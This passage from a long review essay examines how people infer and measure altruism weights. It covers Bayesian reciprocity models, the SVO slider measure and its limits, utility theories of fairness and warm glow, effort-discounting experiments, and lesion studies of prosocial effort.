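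Suppose the chooser prefers brownies. If she doesn't know what her colleague likes, taking one of each looks considerate and taking both brownies looks selfish. If she knows that he prefers cupcakes, the judgments reverse, because taking both brownies gives each of them what they like best. Taking one of each suggests that she wasn't thinking about him.

Davis and colleagues' first model could not explain why, when a colleague's tastes are unknown, it is considerate to leave him one of each treat rather than two of the same kind. Suppose his favourite treat is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 4. Two of the same kind are worth either 20 or 8, which averages 14, the same as one of each. The model worked only once the researchers assumed that a second identical treat is less enjoyable than the first. If it is worth half as much, two of the same kind are worth 10.5 on average, while one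 of each is still worth 14.

The revised model correlated with people's judgments at between 0.87 and 0.91 in three experiments, each with 40 American adults. Two simpler rules did much worse. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.58 for a rule based on how much the chooser gave up and 0.01 for one based on how well her colleague did. The third experiment replaced the named colleague with whoever happened to be working that day, and the results barely changed. People therefore seem to reason the same way about concern for one person and concern for others in general.

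In a fourth experiment, participants instead learned how much the chooser cared and had to infer what she knew. When a caring person took both burgers and left two veggie wraps, participants concluded that she probably thought her colleague preferred wraps. This shows why *w* can be hard to infer from a single act. Someone who takes the last cupcake may not care about others, or may think nobody else wants it.

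### Many choices and more than one weight

Stanley and colleagues tracked people's beliefs over many rounds. In their first experiment, 83 students predicted the choices of four computer characters with fixed preferences. One chose the largest total for both players, one chose what was best for itself, one chose to come out ahead, and one chose to lose. Many choices fitted more than one character, so participants had to narrow down the possibilities gradually.

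A Bayesian model that treated preferences as continuous quantities predicted participants' answers far better than models without learning or without memory. It also outperformed models that sorted the characters into types such as "good" and "evil", but this comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers fitted the continuous model's starting beliefs to each participant but fixed those of the type-based models in advance. People may well use types with less rigid starting beliefs.

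In the second experiment, 73 students played one another. Stanley and colleagues compared 476 utility functions, and the best one included the inequality terms mentioned earlier. An observer who assumes only a single weight can therefore badly misjudge someone's motives. Suppose someone chooses 3 for each of you over 4 for themselves and 5 for you. Using *w* alone, you would have to conclude that *w* is below −0.5, meaning that the person wants to harm you, when they may just dislike having less than you.

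Stanley and colleagues also report that participants, on average, valued their own payoffs about three times as much as their partners'. This would put *w* near one third, well above the one ninth quoted earlier from the same work, so neither figure should be taken as a precise measure of how much people value strangers.

### Caring about people who care back

In a continuing relationship, people also have to decide how to treat someone while still unsure how much that person values them. One famous rule, *tit-for-tat*, is to cooperate first and then copy whatever the other player did last. It was designed for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate but both do badly if both refuse. The rule doesn't specify what to do when the costs, benefits and number of people change from one encounter to the next. Two tit-for-tat players can also keep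 retaliating in turn after a single accidental refusal.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an alternative called the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by a weight:

*w* for another player = the probability that this player is also a Reciprocator

Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator and can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He starts with a 50% belief that she is also a Reciprocator, a 25% belief that she is selfish, and a 25% belief that she is an unconditional altruist. Since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1, he gives. Alice then has the same opportunity and keeps her money. If players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 9%, and he stops giving.

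If Bob had kept his money first, perhaps by accident, Alice's refusal would be much weaker evidence against her, because a Reciprocator who thought Bob was selfish would also refuse. Bob's belief that she is like him would rise to 0.66, enough for him to try giving. Tit-for-tat can't make this distinction, because doing so requires Bob to think about what Alice believes about him.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution, where strategies that earn more become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it outcompeted standard fixed strategies, a family that includes tit-for-tat, and sustained cooperation across a wider range of conditions and error rates. It also came to cooperate when every encounter had different payoffs and options. Unlike people, it had the advantage of a list of possible player types that matched the types in the competition. The simulations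 show that inferring others' weights can benefit an agent, but they don't show that people's concern for others follows this formula.

The formula also has the unattractive consequence that Bob's weight on Alice falls to zero once he is sure she is an unconditional altruist, because unconditional altruists are not Reciprocators. He will then accept her help but help her only when it benefits him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values only other Reciprocators.

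The Reciprocator's rule about whom to value is built in. *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) asks how a person might learn such a rule. Its model learner treats each weight it infers as evidence of a broader principle, such as favouring relatives, favouring one's own group or counting everyone equally. A child who sees her mother make sacrifices for a cousin and an aunt might infer that relatives matter, and expect her mother to help an uncle too.

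The learner then moves its own weights towards those of the people it values. It also adjusts its principles to fit its own attachments, so someone with a close friend in another group may come to care more about the whole group. The theory explains how a few examples could shape a person's concern for people they have never met. But the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations, and other kinds of learning might produce the same pattern.

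### What the games leave out

Very little was at stake in any of these experiments. The adults in the studies by Quillien and by Horner and colleagues imagined the money, and the children played for stickers and crayons. Low stakes matter less when studying how people judge others than when measuring generosity, since people can reason sensibly about imaginary sacrifices. But someone deciding whether to rely on a friend through a long illness has much more to lose from overestimating how much the friend values them, and may want much stronger evidence than two choices.

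The partners also had no reason to pretend. Outside the laboratory, a selfish person may be generous in public to win trust. Suppose you think someone is equally likely to be caring or selfish. If caring people give 90% of the time in private and selfish people 10%, a private gift raises your belief that this person is caring from 0.50 to 0.90. If caring people give 95% of the time in public and selfish people 80%, a public gift raises it only to 0.54. Quillien and colleagues expect people to allow for this, but their model doesn't include it. Davis and colleagues suggest that indirect kindness is useful evidence partly because it is less likely to be for show.

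Finally, most of the models assume that a partner's weight on you stays the same from one choice to the next. Suppose a friend won't give up 6 for you when you are well but does so when you are ill. Illness may have doubled the benefit of the help from 10 to 20, with the friend's weight on you, *w*, unchanged at 0.4, or it may have doubled *w* to 0.8, with the benefit unchanged. Either way, *w* × *B* rises from 4 to 8, and the friend helps. Only a friend whose weight on you had risen would also be more willing to do things unrelated to the illness, such as letting you choose the film. None of these experiments varied the recipient's need, so they can't show whether people draw this distinction.

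## How is a person's concern for others measured?

Like a friend, a researcher has to infer how much someone values other people from their decisions, but the researcher can choose which decisions they face. The most popular set of decisions is the slider measure of social value orientation (SVO), which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). Respondents decide six times how to divide points, which may be worth real money, between themselves and an anonymous other person. Each time, they mark their favourite split on a line between two fixed splits.

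The six lines connect four splits, each of which would suit a different type of person. An altruist wants the other person to have as much as possible (50 for self, 100 for other), a prosocial person likes 85 each, an individualist takes 100 and leaves 50, and a competitor takes 85 and leaves 15 to get the biggest lead. Here is how one respondent, Maya, might answer:

| Item | One end (self/other) | Other end | Maya's choice |
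|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/85 | 85/15 | 85/85 |
| 2 | 85/15 | 100/50 | 100/50 |
| 3 | 50/100 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| 4 | 50/100 | 85/15 | 63/68 |
| 5 | 100/50 | 50/100 | 81/69 |
| 6 | 100/50 | 85/85 | 87/81 |

On average Maya keeps 83.5 points and gives 73. Her score is an angle:

SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)) = arctan(23 / 33.5) ≈ 34.5°

Subtracting 50 from both averages means that the angle is measured from the centre of the circle on which the four splits roughly lie. Someone who gives the other person 50 on average scores zero, and someone who gives less scores below zero.

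Murphy and colleagues class people as competitive below −12.04°, individualistic from there to 22.45°, prosocial up to 57.15° and altruistic above that. Each boundary is halfway between the angles that perfectly consistent members of two neighbouring types would score. The researchers recommend using the angle itself rather than the categories, which can mislead. Someone who marks the middle of all six lines expresses no preference, but scores 22.6°, just enough to be classed as prosocial. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* confirms that the measure sorts random answers unevenly across the categories.

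Researchers can use the items to check for careless answering, because each item compares two of the four types. Maya's choices rank prosocial first, then individualistic, altruistic and competitive, which was the most common order among Murphy and colleagues' respondents (27%). If she had instead ranked prosocial above individualistic, individualistic above altruistic, and altruistic above prosocial, a researcher would have reason to discard her answers.

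### Why the angle isn't an altruism weight

Maya's altruism weight, *w*, would equal the tangent of her angle if she had chosen from splits arranged along a circle. Some engineers make this conversion when they use SVO as a planning objective for machines. For her angle of 34.5°, it would mean that she values a stranger's points at 0.69 of her own. Along a straight line, though, she gives up the same number of points at every step, and the other person gains the same number. If the first step is worth taking, so is the last, and someone who maximises their own payoff plus *w* times the other person's will always go to one end.

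Qi (2024), in *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, points out that the angle of such a person would move in jumps as *w* rises. Working through the six items gives these values:

| Altruism weight | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.26° | Competitive |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.82° | Individualistic |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.82° | Individualistic |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.61° | Prosocial |
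| 0.43 to 1 | 37.09° | Prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.91° | Prosocial |
| Above 2.33 | 61.39° | Altruistic |

So the measure can't distinguish a weight of 0.45 from one of 0.95. It also can't distinguish the weight of one ninth that Stanley and colleagues' participants gave a stranger from a weight of 0.4, although only someone with the second weight would give up 3 for a stranger to gain 10. Murphy and colleagues describe 7.82°, the most common score in their sample, as perfectly individualistic. Some of the people with that score may well have cared about the other person, but not enough to change their choices on these six lines. That would fit with *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025), a review of the economic literature, which concludes that purely self-interested people are a minority.

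Maya doesn't fit anywhere in the table because she stopped partway along three of the lines. She may have been careless, she may dislike inequality, or each extra point may be worth a little less to her than the one before, which would make intermediate splits more attractive.

Qi's own measure replaces the six lines with a single curve, along which respondents give up steadily more of their own points for each extra point the other person gets. At position 0.4 on the slider, giving the other person one more point means giving up 0.4 of a point, and at position 1 it means giving up a whole point. Respondents should keep moving the slider until this amount equals the weight they place on the other person, so one answer is enough to reveal that weight. Among 30 Americans making imaginary choices, two answers about the same person correlated at 0.86, compared with 0.95 for two rounds of the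 six-item measure. But many answers clustered at 0.67, the position where both people got the same amount, so a respondent who only wanted an equal split would have appeared to have a weight of two thirds.

### Equality, welfare and the pleasure of giving

Economists have several utility functions for people like this. Let *s* be the helper's payoff and *o* the other person's. In the theory of *inequality aversion*, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, the helper cares about their own payoff and about the gap:

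*U* = *s* − α × max(*o* − *s*, 0) − β × max(*s* − *o*, 0)

Here α is how much the helper minds being behind, and β is how much they mind being ahead. When the helper is ahead, handing over one point lowers their own score by 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so a helper with β above 0.5 will give until the two are equal and then stop. A fixed weight can't produce this pattern. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, but the choosers in Stanley and colleagues' study minded being ahead more.

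Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin argued in 2002 that people also like to see others do well, especially those who have less. Their *social welfare preferences* give the other person a positive weight in both positions:

*U* = (1 − ρ)*s* + ρ*o* when the helper is ahead

*U* = (1 − σ)*s* + σ*o* when the helper is behind

The weight ρ is at least as large as σ, so the other person's gains still count when that person is better off than the helper, but they count for less. A further term, left out here, reduces the weight on someone who has behaved badly.

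In James Andreoni's theory of *warm glow*, from around 1990, people get something out of the act of giving itself. His general function has three ingredients: the giver's own consumption, the total that the cause receives, and the giver's own contribution. A simple version for two people is:

*U* = *s* + *w* × *o* + *a* × *g*

where *g* is the amount the helper gives up and *a* is the pleasure each unit brings. With *a* = 0 this is the ordinary helping rule. With *w* = 0 the helper enjoys giving but doesn't care what happens to the recipient.

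Suppose two people have 50 each, and one of them, the helper, can give up 5 so that the other gains 30, leaving them with 45 and 80. The table uses α at 0.5, σ at 0.2, and *a* at 1.5 with *w* at zero. In the last column, the other person will instead get the 30 from somebody else if the helper keeps the 5.

| Theory | Utility of keeping | Utility of giving | Decision | Decision if the other person gets the 30 anyway |
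|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | 50 | 27.5 | Keep | Keep |
| Social welfare | 50 | 52 | Give | Keep |
| Warm glow | 50 | 52.5 | Give | Give |

The inequality-averse helper refuses a trade that would increase the pair's total payoff by 25, because the helper would end up with less than the recipient. The other two helpers both give, and only the last column shows that one cares about the recipient and the other about giving. An SVO score can't distinguish these motives, because the respondent's own choices determine every point the other person receives in the slider task.

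The slider measure has nine optional items that separate a preference for equality from a preference for large totals. In one, the choices run from 50/100 to 100/90. Someone who wants the largest total takes 100/90, and someone who wants equality stops at about 92 each. Murphy and colleagues gave these items to 79 people with consistently prosocial answers. The most common pattern was to maximise the total every time (29%), but a slim majority (54%) were closer overall to equality. The six main items would have given both groups similar angles, such as 37.09° for someone with a weight of 0.8 and 37.48° for someone who always picks the most equal split.

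### Stability and prediction

If SVO is a lasting trait, a person's score should stay stable over time. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between scores a week apart, but in a sample of only 46 people. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) followed 495 Dutch adults for six months. Scores from the first and last months correlated at 0.66. Among the 230 people who answered every month, the intra-class correlation, which is roughly the share of variation due to lasting differences between people, was 0.78. The study excluded about 14% of responses for inconsistency, which probably raised these correlations. Scores clustered around 8° and 35°, close to the two angles that the first table of weights would predict for most moderately generous people.

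That is respectable for a questionnaire that takes a few minutes. However, the points were imaginary, and de Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the correlation was 0.75 when people weren't paid for their choices and only 0.35 when they were. The paid group had just 62 people, so the difference may be due to chance, but the experiment would be worth repeating.

SVO predicts behaviour in games modestly and fairly consistently. Much of the evidence comes from *social dilemmas*, which are the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for two or more players. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 when players were unpaid and 0.23 when they were paid, which suggests that some people were generous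 only when no money was at stake.

A larger analysis casts doubt on that reading. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six economic games and found no sign that payment weakened the link with SVO. SVO had the strongest overall correlation with prosocial behaviour (0.26), followed by proneness to guilt (0.22). The correlation for self-control was close to zero, though one might expect self-control to matter when generosity is costly.

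A correlation of 0.26 still accounts for only about 7% of the differences between people. SVO also has an unfair advantage over other measures, as Thielmann and colleagues acknowledge, because it is itself a set of choices about dividing points, similar to the games about dividing money that it is used to predict. However, people's behaviour in one game correlates with their behaviour in another at only around 0.40, so no measure of personality could be expected to do much better.

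The correlation varied by game. It was 0.32 in the *dictator game*, where one person divides money and the other has no say, and 0.40 for trustees deciding how much to send back in the trust game. It was −0.03 for responders in the *ultimatum game*, who can accept a proposed split or reject it and leave both players with nothing. Thielmann and colleagues attribute this last result to responders having no opportunity to exploit anyone. The utility functions suggest another explanation. If the offer is 20 out of 100, a responder who places positive weight on the proposer's payoff should accept, while an inequality-averse responder with α = 0.5 should reject, because accepting has a utility of 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 and rejecting has a utility of 0. Both count as prosocial on the slider, so their responses could cancel out.

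Cooperation also depends on what people expect from the other player. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, estimated that nearly two fifths of the link between SVO and cooperation arises because prosocial people expect more cooperation from others. Individualists and competitors also cooperated more when they expected their partner to. A researcher who estimates *w* from someone's choices in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be measuring trust as well as concern. The data are correlational, so cooperating could also lead people to expect more cooperation from others.

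Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocial people donated more to good causes, volunteered more and did more for the environment outside the laboratory, although the link between prosociality and everyday helping is much less clear. Giving to a charity resembles the slider task in that the beneficiary is usually a stranger.

### A weight for each relationship

Most of the people we help are people we know. In Qi's experiment, the 30 participants each named ten people they knew, including relatives, friends, colleagues and adversaries, and ranked them by closeness. The average weight ranged from 0.86 for the closest person, which is nearly full concern, to −0.86 for the most distant, which is spite. At −0.86, participants said they would give up 86 cents to take a dollar away from that person. Two of the ten names had to be adversaries, so this range is wider than most people would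 encounter in an ordinary week.

Psychologists call the decline in generosity with social distance *social discounting*. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin described it in 2006 with a formula borrowed from research on how rewards lose value when people have to wait for them. Written in terms of altruism weights, it is:

*w*(*N*) = *w*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

*N* is the other person's place in a list of the people closest to the helper, *w*₀ is the weight at zero distance, and *k* sets how steeply concern falls. With *w*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.05, the weight is 0.95 for the closest person, 0.67 for the tenth and 0.17 for the hundredth. Concern falls quickly among friends, then levels off among near-strangers. The formula can't produce a negative weight when *w*₀ is positive, so it doesn't cover enemies.

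Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, looked for a part of the brain that adjusts this curve. They studied five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that had damaged their basolateral amygdala but left the rest of the amygdala intact. The amygdala is a small structure deep in each side of the brain. These five people and 16 matched controls decided how much money to share with each of eight people, ranging from the person closest to them (distance 1) to a random stranger (distance 100). The people with amygdala damage shared less overall, and their generosity fell more sharply with distance. Differences in empathy, personality or social network size did not explain this.

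Kalenscher and colleagues predicted that the region would help adjust generosity to the relationship but would not be necessary for generosity itself. The steeper curve fits that prediction. But the group was also less generous overall, and with only five people it is hard to tell how much the damage affected *k* and how much it affected concern in general.

A measure that uses only strangers can't separate *w*₀ from *k*. A second helper with a *w*₀ of 0.25 and a *k* of 0.005 has the same weight on the hundredth person as the helper above, 0.17, so both would score 7.82° if the slider paired them with that person. But if a close friend needs something worth 10 that costs 3 to provide, the first helper has a weight of 0.95 and will almost certainly help, while the second has a weight of 0.25 and probably won't.

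One number per person is therefore enough to predict roughly how someone will treat a stranger in a game, and its stability over months shows that people do differ in how they treat strangers. For anyone the helper knows, the weight has to be specific to the relationship. A person's SVO is probably best understood as one point on their own curve of concern against social distance, at the far end where strangers are. Most everyday helping is for people closer than that.

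## How much cost and effort will people accept to help?

People give up points to be generous in the slider task, whereas carrying a neighbour's shopping upstairs takes effort. People dislike effort enough to turn down a larger reward if earning it is too much work. Psychologists call the reward's loss of value due to effort *effort discounting*, and models of it quantify the *C* in the helping rule.

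The version that has fitted best in studies of helping is *parabolic*:

value = *R* − *K* × *E*²

*R* is the reward, *E* is the effort as a share of the person's maximum, and *K* is how strongly the person dislikes effort. Suppose a job has a reward of 6 and takes 70% of a person's maximum effort. For someone with *K* = 4, its value is 6 − 4 × 0.7², or about 4.0. For someone with *K* = 8, it is about 2.1. If resting is worth 3 to both, the first person will probably do the job and the second probably won't.

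In the *linear* form, *R* − *K* × *E*, every extra bit of effort costs the same. In the *hyperbolic* form, *R* / (1 + *K* × *E*), the first bit does the most damage. The table gives the value of the same reward of 6 under each form, with *K* chosen so that all three agree at 70% effort:

| Effort | Parabolic (*K* = 4) | Linear (*K* = 2.8) | Hyperbolic (*K* = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
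| 50% | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Someone with parabolic discounting does small favours almost for free but becomes reluctant quickly as the work gets hard.

### Squeezing for a stranger

Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*, measured how hard 38 young adults could squeeze a handgrip, then gave them 200 choices. Each time, they could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze at 30% to 70% of their maximum to earn two to ten credits. On half the trials, the credits went to a stranger, whom they had seen only as a gloved hand waving from behind a door. The stranger was really the researchers' assistant, and the analysis excluded two people who had realized this.

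Participants accepted 79% of the offers to work for themselves and 54% of the offers to work for the stranger, and the gap widened as the work got harder. After choosing to work, they also squeezed less hard for the stranger than for themselves. Lockwood and colleagues had found both effects with the same task in 2017 and described people as "superficially prosocial".

That description seems a little harsh. The stranger lost credits because participants chose to rest, not because they squeezed less hard. To earn the credits, participants had to keep their grip above a line on the screen for a total of one second, and squeezing harder than that earned nothing extra. They succeeded on 97% of trials for either person and stayed above the line just as long for both.

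*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020) also found that people were less willing to work for others than for themselves when the task was clicking on boxes instead of gripping. Depow, Lin and Inzlicht (2021) report in *Deciding Who to Help* that people also generally avoided mental effort for a stranger, and even for a charity that mattered to them.

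### From effort to an altruism weight

In the model that Lockwood and colleagues chose, the median *K* was 0.07 when people worked for themselves and 0.15 when they worked for the stranger. These values are far below 4 and 8 because the model appears to count effort in levels from 2 to 6, not as a fraction. The hardest squeeze would then take 0.07 × 6², or about 2.5 credits, off a person's own reward and 5.4 off the stranger's. Resting earned one credit, so a person with these values should accept the hardest squeeze when it earns more than 3.5 credits for themselves or more than 6.4 for the stranger.

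Taken literally, this means that the same squeeze is twice as unpleasant when somebody else benefits. It seems more natural to suppose that the squeeze costs the same and the stranger's credits count for less. If the helper multiplies those credits by an altruism weight *w*, working is better than resting when:

*w* × *R* − *K* × *E*² > *w* × 1

Dividing both sides by *w* gives:

*R* − (*K* / *w*) × *E*² > 1

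A researcher who leaves out *w* will therefore find a larger *K* for the stranger, equal to the ordinary *K* divided by *w*. The two medians imply a *w* of about 0.07 / 0.15, or 0.47. This is higher than both of Stanley and colleagues' estimates of the weight their participants gave a stranger's money, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

The two interpretations differ in how consistent people's choices should be. A low weight on the stranger's credits shrinks the differences in value between the options, so choices for the stranger should be noisier, as if β were multiplied by *w*. If effort for others is more unpleasant, β needn't change. The 2022 data are ambiguous. A model with one β for both recipients fitted best for 66% of participants, but a model with two had a slightly better total score. In a later study with 80 people, described below, the two-β model did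 clearly better, and choices for the stranger were less consistent. Overall, the evidence leans towards a lower weight on the stranger's credits, although neither study tested a model with a single *K* and a weight on those credits alone.

The 2022 brain scans give some support to the other interpretation. In the anterior cingulate gyrus, a fold of cortex near the midline of the brain, activity patterns reflected how much effort an offer required when the stranger would benefit, but not when the participant would. These patterns were stronger in people who reported sharing others' feelings more (a correlation of 0.39, from only 38 people). Activity in other regions reflected the overall value of offers for both recipients. The brain may therefore process effort for others partly separately from effort for oneself, even if it compares the final values in the same way.

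### Pain and missed opportunities

In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (2025), 50 participants could squeeze to reduce the number of painful shocks that they or another person would receive. They were about as willing to work for the other person as for themselves, and squeezed equally hard for both.

A general weight of 0.47 on strangers can't explain this. A shock may matter more than a few credits, but it matters more to both people, so with the same weight participants should still have worked less for the other person. Their weight on the stranger must have been higher for pain than for money. Matthew Apps, the senior author of the 2017 study, drew a similar contrast in the University of Oxford's *Helping others can be too much effort*, saying that people are very willing to spare others physical harm but less willing to give up money for them. People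 may feel more responsible for harm they could have prevented than for a bonus they failed to earn for someone.

The cost of helping also includes whatever else the helper could be doing, which economists call the *opportunity cost*. Vogel, Priestley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments*, borrowed an idea from research on animals. A bird surrounded by good prey ignores poor prey, but eats it when there is little else. In the study, 510 people watched a film and could interrupt it to earn a reward by rapidly pressing a button or squeezing a grip. In "rich" blocks most of the rewards on offer were good, and in "poor" blocks most were not.

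Participants were more likely to accept the same offer in a poor block, and the difference was larger when a stranger would benefit. In the first of the three samples, they interrupted the film for the stranger 46% of the time. When asked afterwards, they thought they had been more likely to respond in the *rich* blocks, so they seem not to have noticed the pattern in their choices.

"Poor" describes the offers, not the participants, so the experiment doesn't show that people with less money are more generous. All the offers in a block were for the same person, so someone who passed up a small reward for the stranger in a rich block may have been waiting for a chance to earn the stranger more. A refusal can therefore come from a sensible plan for helping as well as from a low *w*, and a model that treats each request separately will underestimate *w* when there is such a plan.

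### When brain damage changes the balance

Brain scans show which regions are active during a choice, but not whether the choice depends on them. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) tested whether such choices depend on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain. Scanning studies have linked this region to reward, effort and social decisions. The researchers gave the grip task to 25 patients with damage there, 15 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. Most of the patients had suffered bleeding around the brain at least two years earlier.

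The patients with ventromedial damage earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either comparison group did, but roughly as much for themselves. They could do the work and wanted the money, so general apathy doesn't explain the result. When they chose to work, they squeezed hard enough on 87% of trials for the stranger and 95% for themselves, compared with 97% and 98% in the healthy group. The stranger therefore received fewer credits because of the patients' weak effort, which wasn't the case with the young adults in the scanner.

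The fitted values of *K* can be converted to altruism weights in the same way as before:

| Group | *K* for self ÷ *K* for stranger (implied *w*) |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.54 |
| Damage elsewhere | 0.62 |
| Ventromedial damage | 0.29 |

On this reading, the damage roughly halved the weight patients gave to the stranger's credits. It also changed how they responded to effort in general. Patients with ventromedial damage accepted fewer of the easiest offers than healthy people did (81% against 92%), but about as many of the hardest (63% against 64%). An increase in *K* alone would have reduced acceptance most for the hardest offers.

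The researchers then compared patients by where in the region their damage was. Patients with damage on the inner surface, near the midline, had a larger gap between working for themselves and working for the stranger, because they were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Patients with damage further to the side had a smaller gap than those with damage elsewhere in the region, because they worked more for the stranger and somewhat less for themselves.

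The group average combines at least two opposing effects, and a group with a different mix of injuries might have had a different average. The results therefore don't justify thinking of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a place where the brain stores concern for others. The finding about the side of the region is also less secure, because it comes from comparisons among only 25 patients, and it doesn't mean that damage there makes people more generous. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, found that damage to the region also impairs learning which choices benefit someone else, so the problem isn't limited to effort.

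### Generous acts that are mistakes

Every model so far needs some noise, and adding it with softmax leaves its source unexplained. In 2015, Cendri Hutcherson, Benjamin Bushong and Antonio Rangel offered an explanation based on choices about money for oneself and another person. In their *drift-diffusion model*, a person forms a rough impression of the offer's value at each moment. Each impression is the sum of their own payoff and the other person's, each multiplied by a weight, plus random error. The person adds up these impressions until the total reaches an upper limit, at which they accept, or a lower limit, at which they refuse.

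In the simplest version, where the limits are fixed and equally far from the starting point, the chance of accepting follows the softmax formula exactly. The inverse temperature β is twice the distance to a limit, divided by the variance of the noise. β is higher for people who wait for more evidence before deciding and for people whose impressions are more accurate.

For the earlier helper with *w* = 0.2, giving up 3 so that someone else gains 10 has a net value of −1, but with β = 1 she still helps 27% of the time. By her own weights, each of these acts is a mistake. If she decides more carefully by doubling the distance to both limits, β rises to 2 and she helps only 12% of the time. For a helper with *w* = 0.4, the same extra care raises the chance of helping from 73% to 88%.

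This matters for the old question of whether people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection, or the reverse. In this model, time pressure makes the first helper more generous and the second less generous, and neither has a separate instinct to overcome. If time pressure increases giving in an experiment, the reason may simply be that many of the participants are like the first helper.

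Response times have a similar explanation. Someone who values their own payoff more than other people's will mostly be generous when the decision is close, and close decisions take longer. Slow generosity therefore doesn't necessarily mean the person was resisting temptation. Lockwood and colleagues' participants took 1.16 seconds to decide whether to work for the stranger and 1.07 seconds when working for themselves. They accepted about half the offers to work for the stranger, so many of those decisions were probably close, though the researchers didn't fit a model of this kind.

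It is hard to say that any particular act was a mistake, because that judgment depends on the researcher having the right weights and on the person's weights staying the same throughout the task. If someone gave deliberately out of a moment of guilt that the equation leaves out, the gift would look like a mistake. The model is more useful for large numbers of choices, where it implies that counting generous acts will overstate how much fairly selfish people care about others and understate how much very caring people do.

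### Does the rule work outside the laboratory?

Grip strength and credits are easy to control, but they are a long way from a shopper who can't reach a can. Wu and colleagues' study of a hundred everyday scenes, introduced at the start, is the broadest test so far of whether people also weigh costs and benefits there. The scenes varied enormously, with between 22% and 99% of people saying they would help. On a scale from −5 to 5, average willingness depended on both factors:

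| | Low cost to helper | High cost to helper |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | 2.77 | 1.96 |
| Low benefit | 1.37 | 0.03 |

People were most willing to help with heavy belongings, which brought a moderate benefit with little burden on the helper. They were least willing to do things for the community, such as drafting a letter to the government. The winning model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the share of people helping, so they account for about two thirds of the variation between scenes.

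In that model, the weights on cost and benefit add up to one. It outperformed a model with separate weights, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people who care more about cost care less about benefit.

This doesn't follow, because the softmax formula multiplies every term by β, so only the products matter. With β = 2, a cost weight of 0.3, a benefit weight of 0.2 and an inclination of 0.1, the products are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The single-weight model gives the same products with β = 1, a cost weight of 0.6 (which makes the benefit weight 0.4) and an inclination of 0.2. Apart from the limits the researchers placed on the parameters, the two models make the same predictions, and the model with separate weights loses the comparison because it has an unnecessary parameter. People who care a lot about both cost and benefit would have a high β in the single-weight model.

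The model's parameters were also weakly related to personality. Empathic concern had a correlation of 0.48 with overall willingness to help, but only 0.16 with the model's measure of a person's inclination to help, so fitting the model made the link harder to see. The weight on cost had an equally small correlation with sensitivity to punishment.

SVO did not correlate significantly with willingness to help, and made little difference in any type of scene. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because SVO measures how people divide one resource, such as money, while everyday helpers give up time or strength so that someone else gains something different. That is plausible, and fits the contrast between credits and electric shocks. The measurement methods may also have contributed. An empathy questionnaire and a question about whether you would help both ask people to describe themselves,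 so someone who likes to appear kind will score high on both, whereas the SVO slider task asks people to make choices.

Participants said they would help in 72% of cases, which probably overstates how often they really would. In Lugrin and colleagues' experiment, people strongly approved of giving up a bonus for someone else but did so only a third of the time. Wu and colleagues also told participants to assume that they were able to help and that nobody would identify them if they didn't. These assumptions make the answers easier to interpret but less like daily life. When participants could add their own comments, 112 of the 118 that raised a new consideration explained why they would not help, for example because they might make things worse or lacked the ability. Participants also only imagined helping, which isn't tiring. *Everyday helping is associated with enhanced mood but greater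 stress* (2024) found that people's real acts of help went with better mood, but also with more stress when helping felt more effortful.

The model takes its costs and benefits from average ratings, so a high weight on cost could mean either that a person cares more than others about the same inconvenience or that they expect more inconvenience.

The benefit score is the bigger problem for measuring altruism because it mixes the recipient's gains with the helper's. It also includes a rating of how strongly other people would think that one should help, which predicted willingness better than any other single rating. The model may therefore succeed partly because people say they would help where they think help is expected. To separate these influences, researchers would need scenes where help does a stranger a lot of good but brings the helper little credit or relief.

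## How do people learn which actions benefit others?

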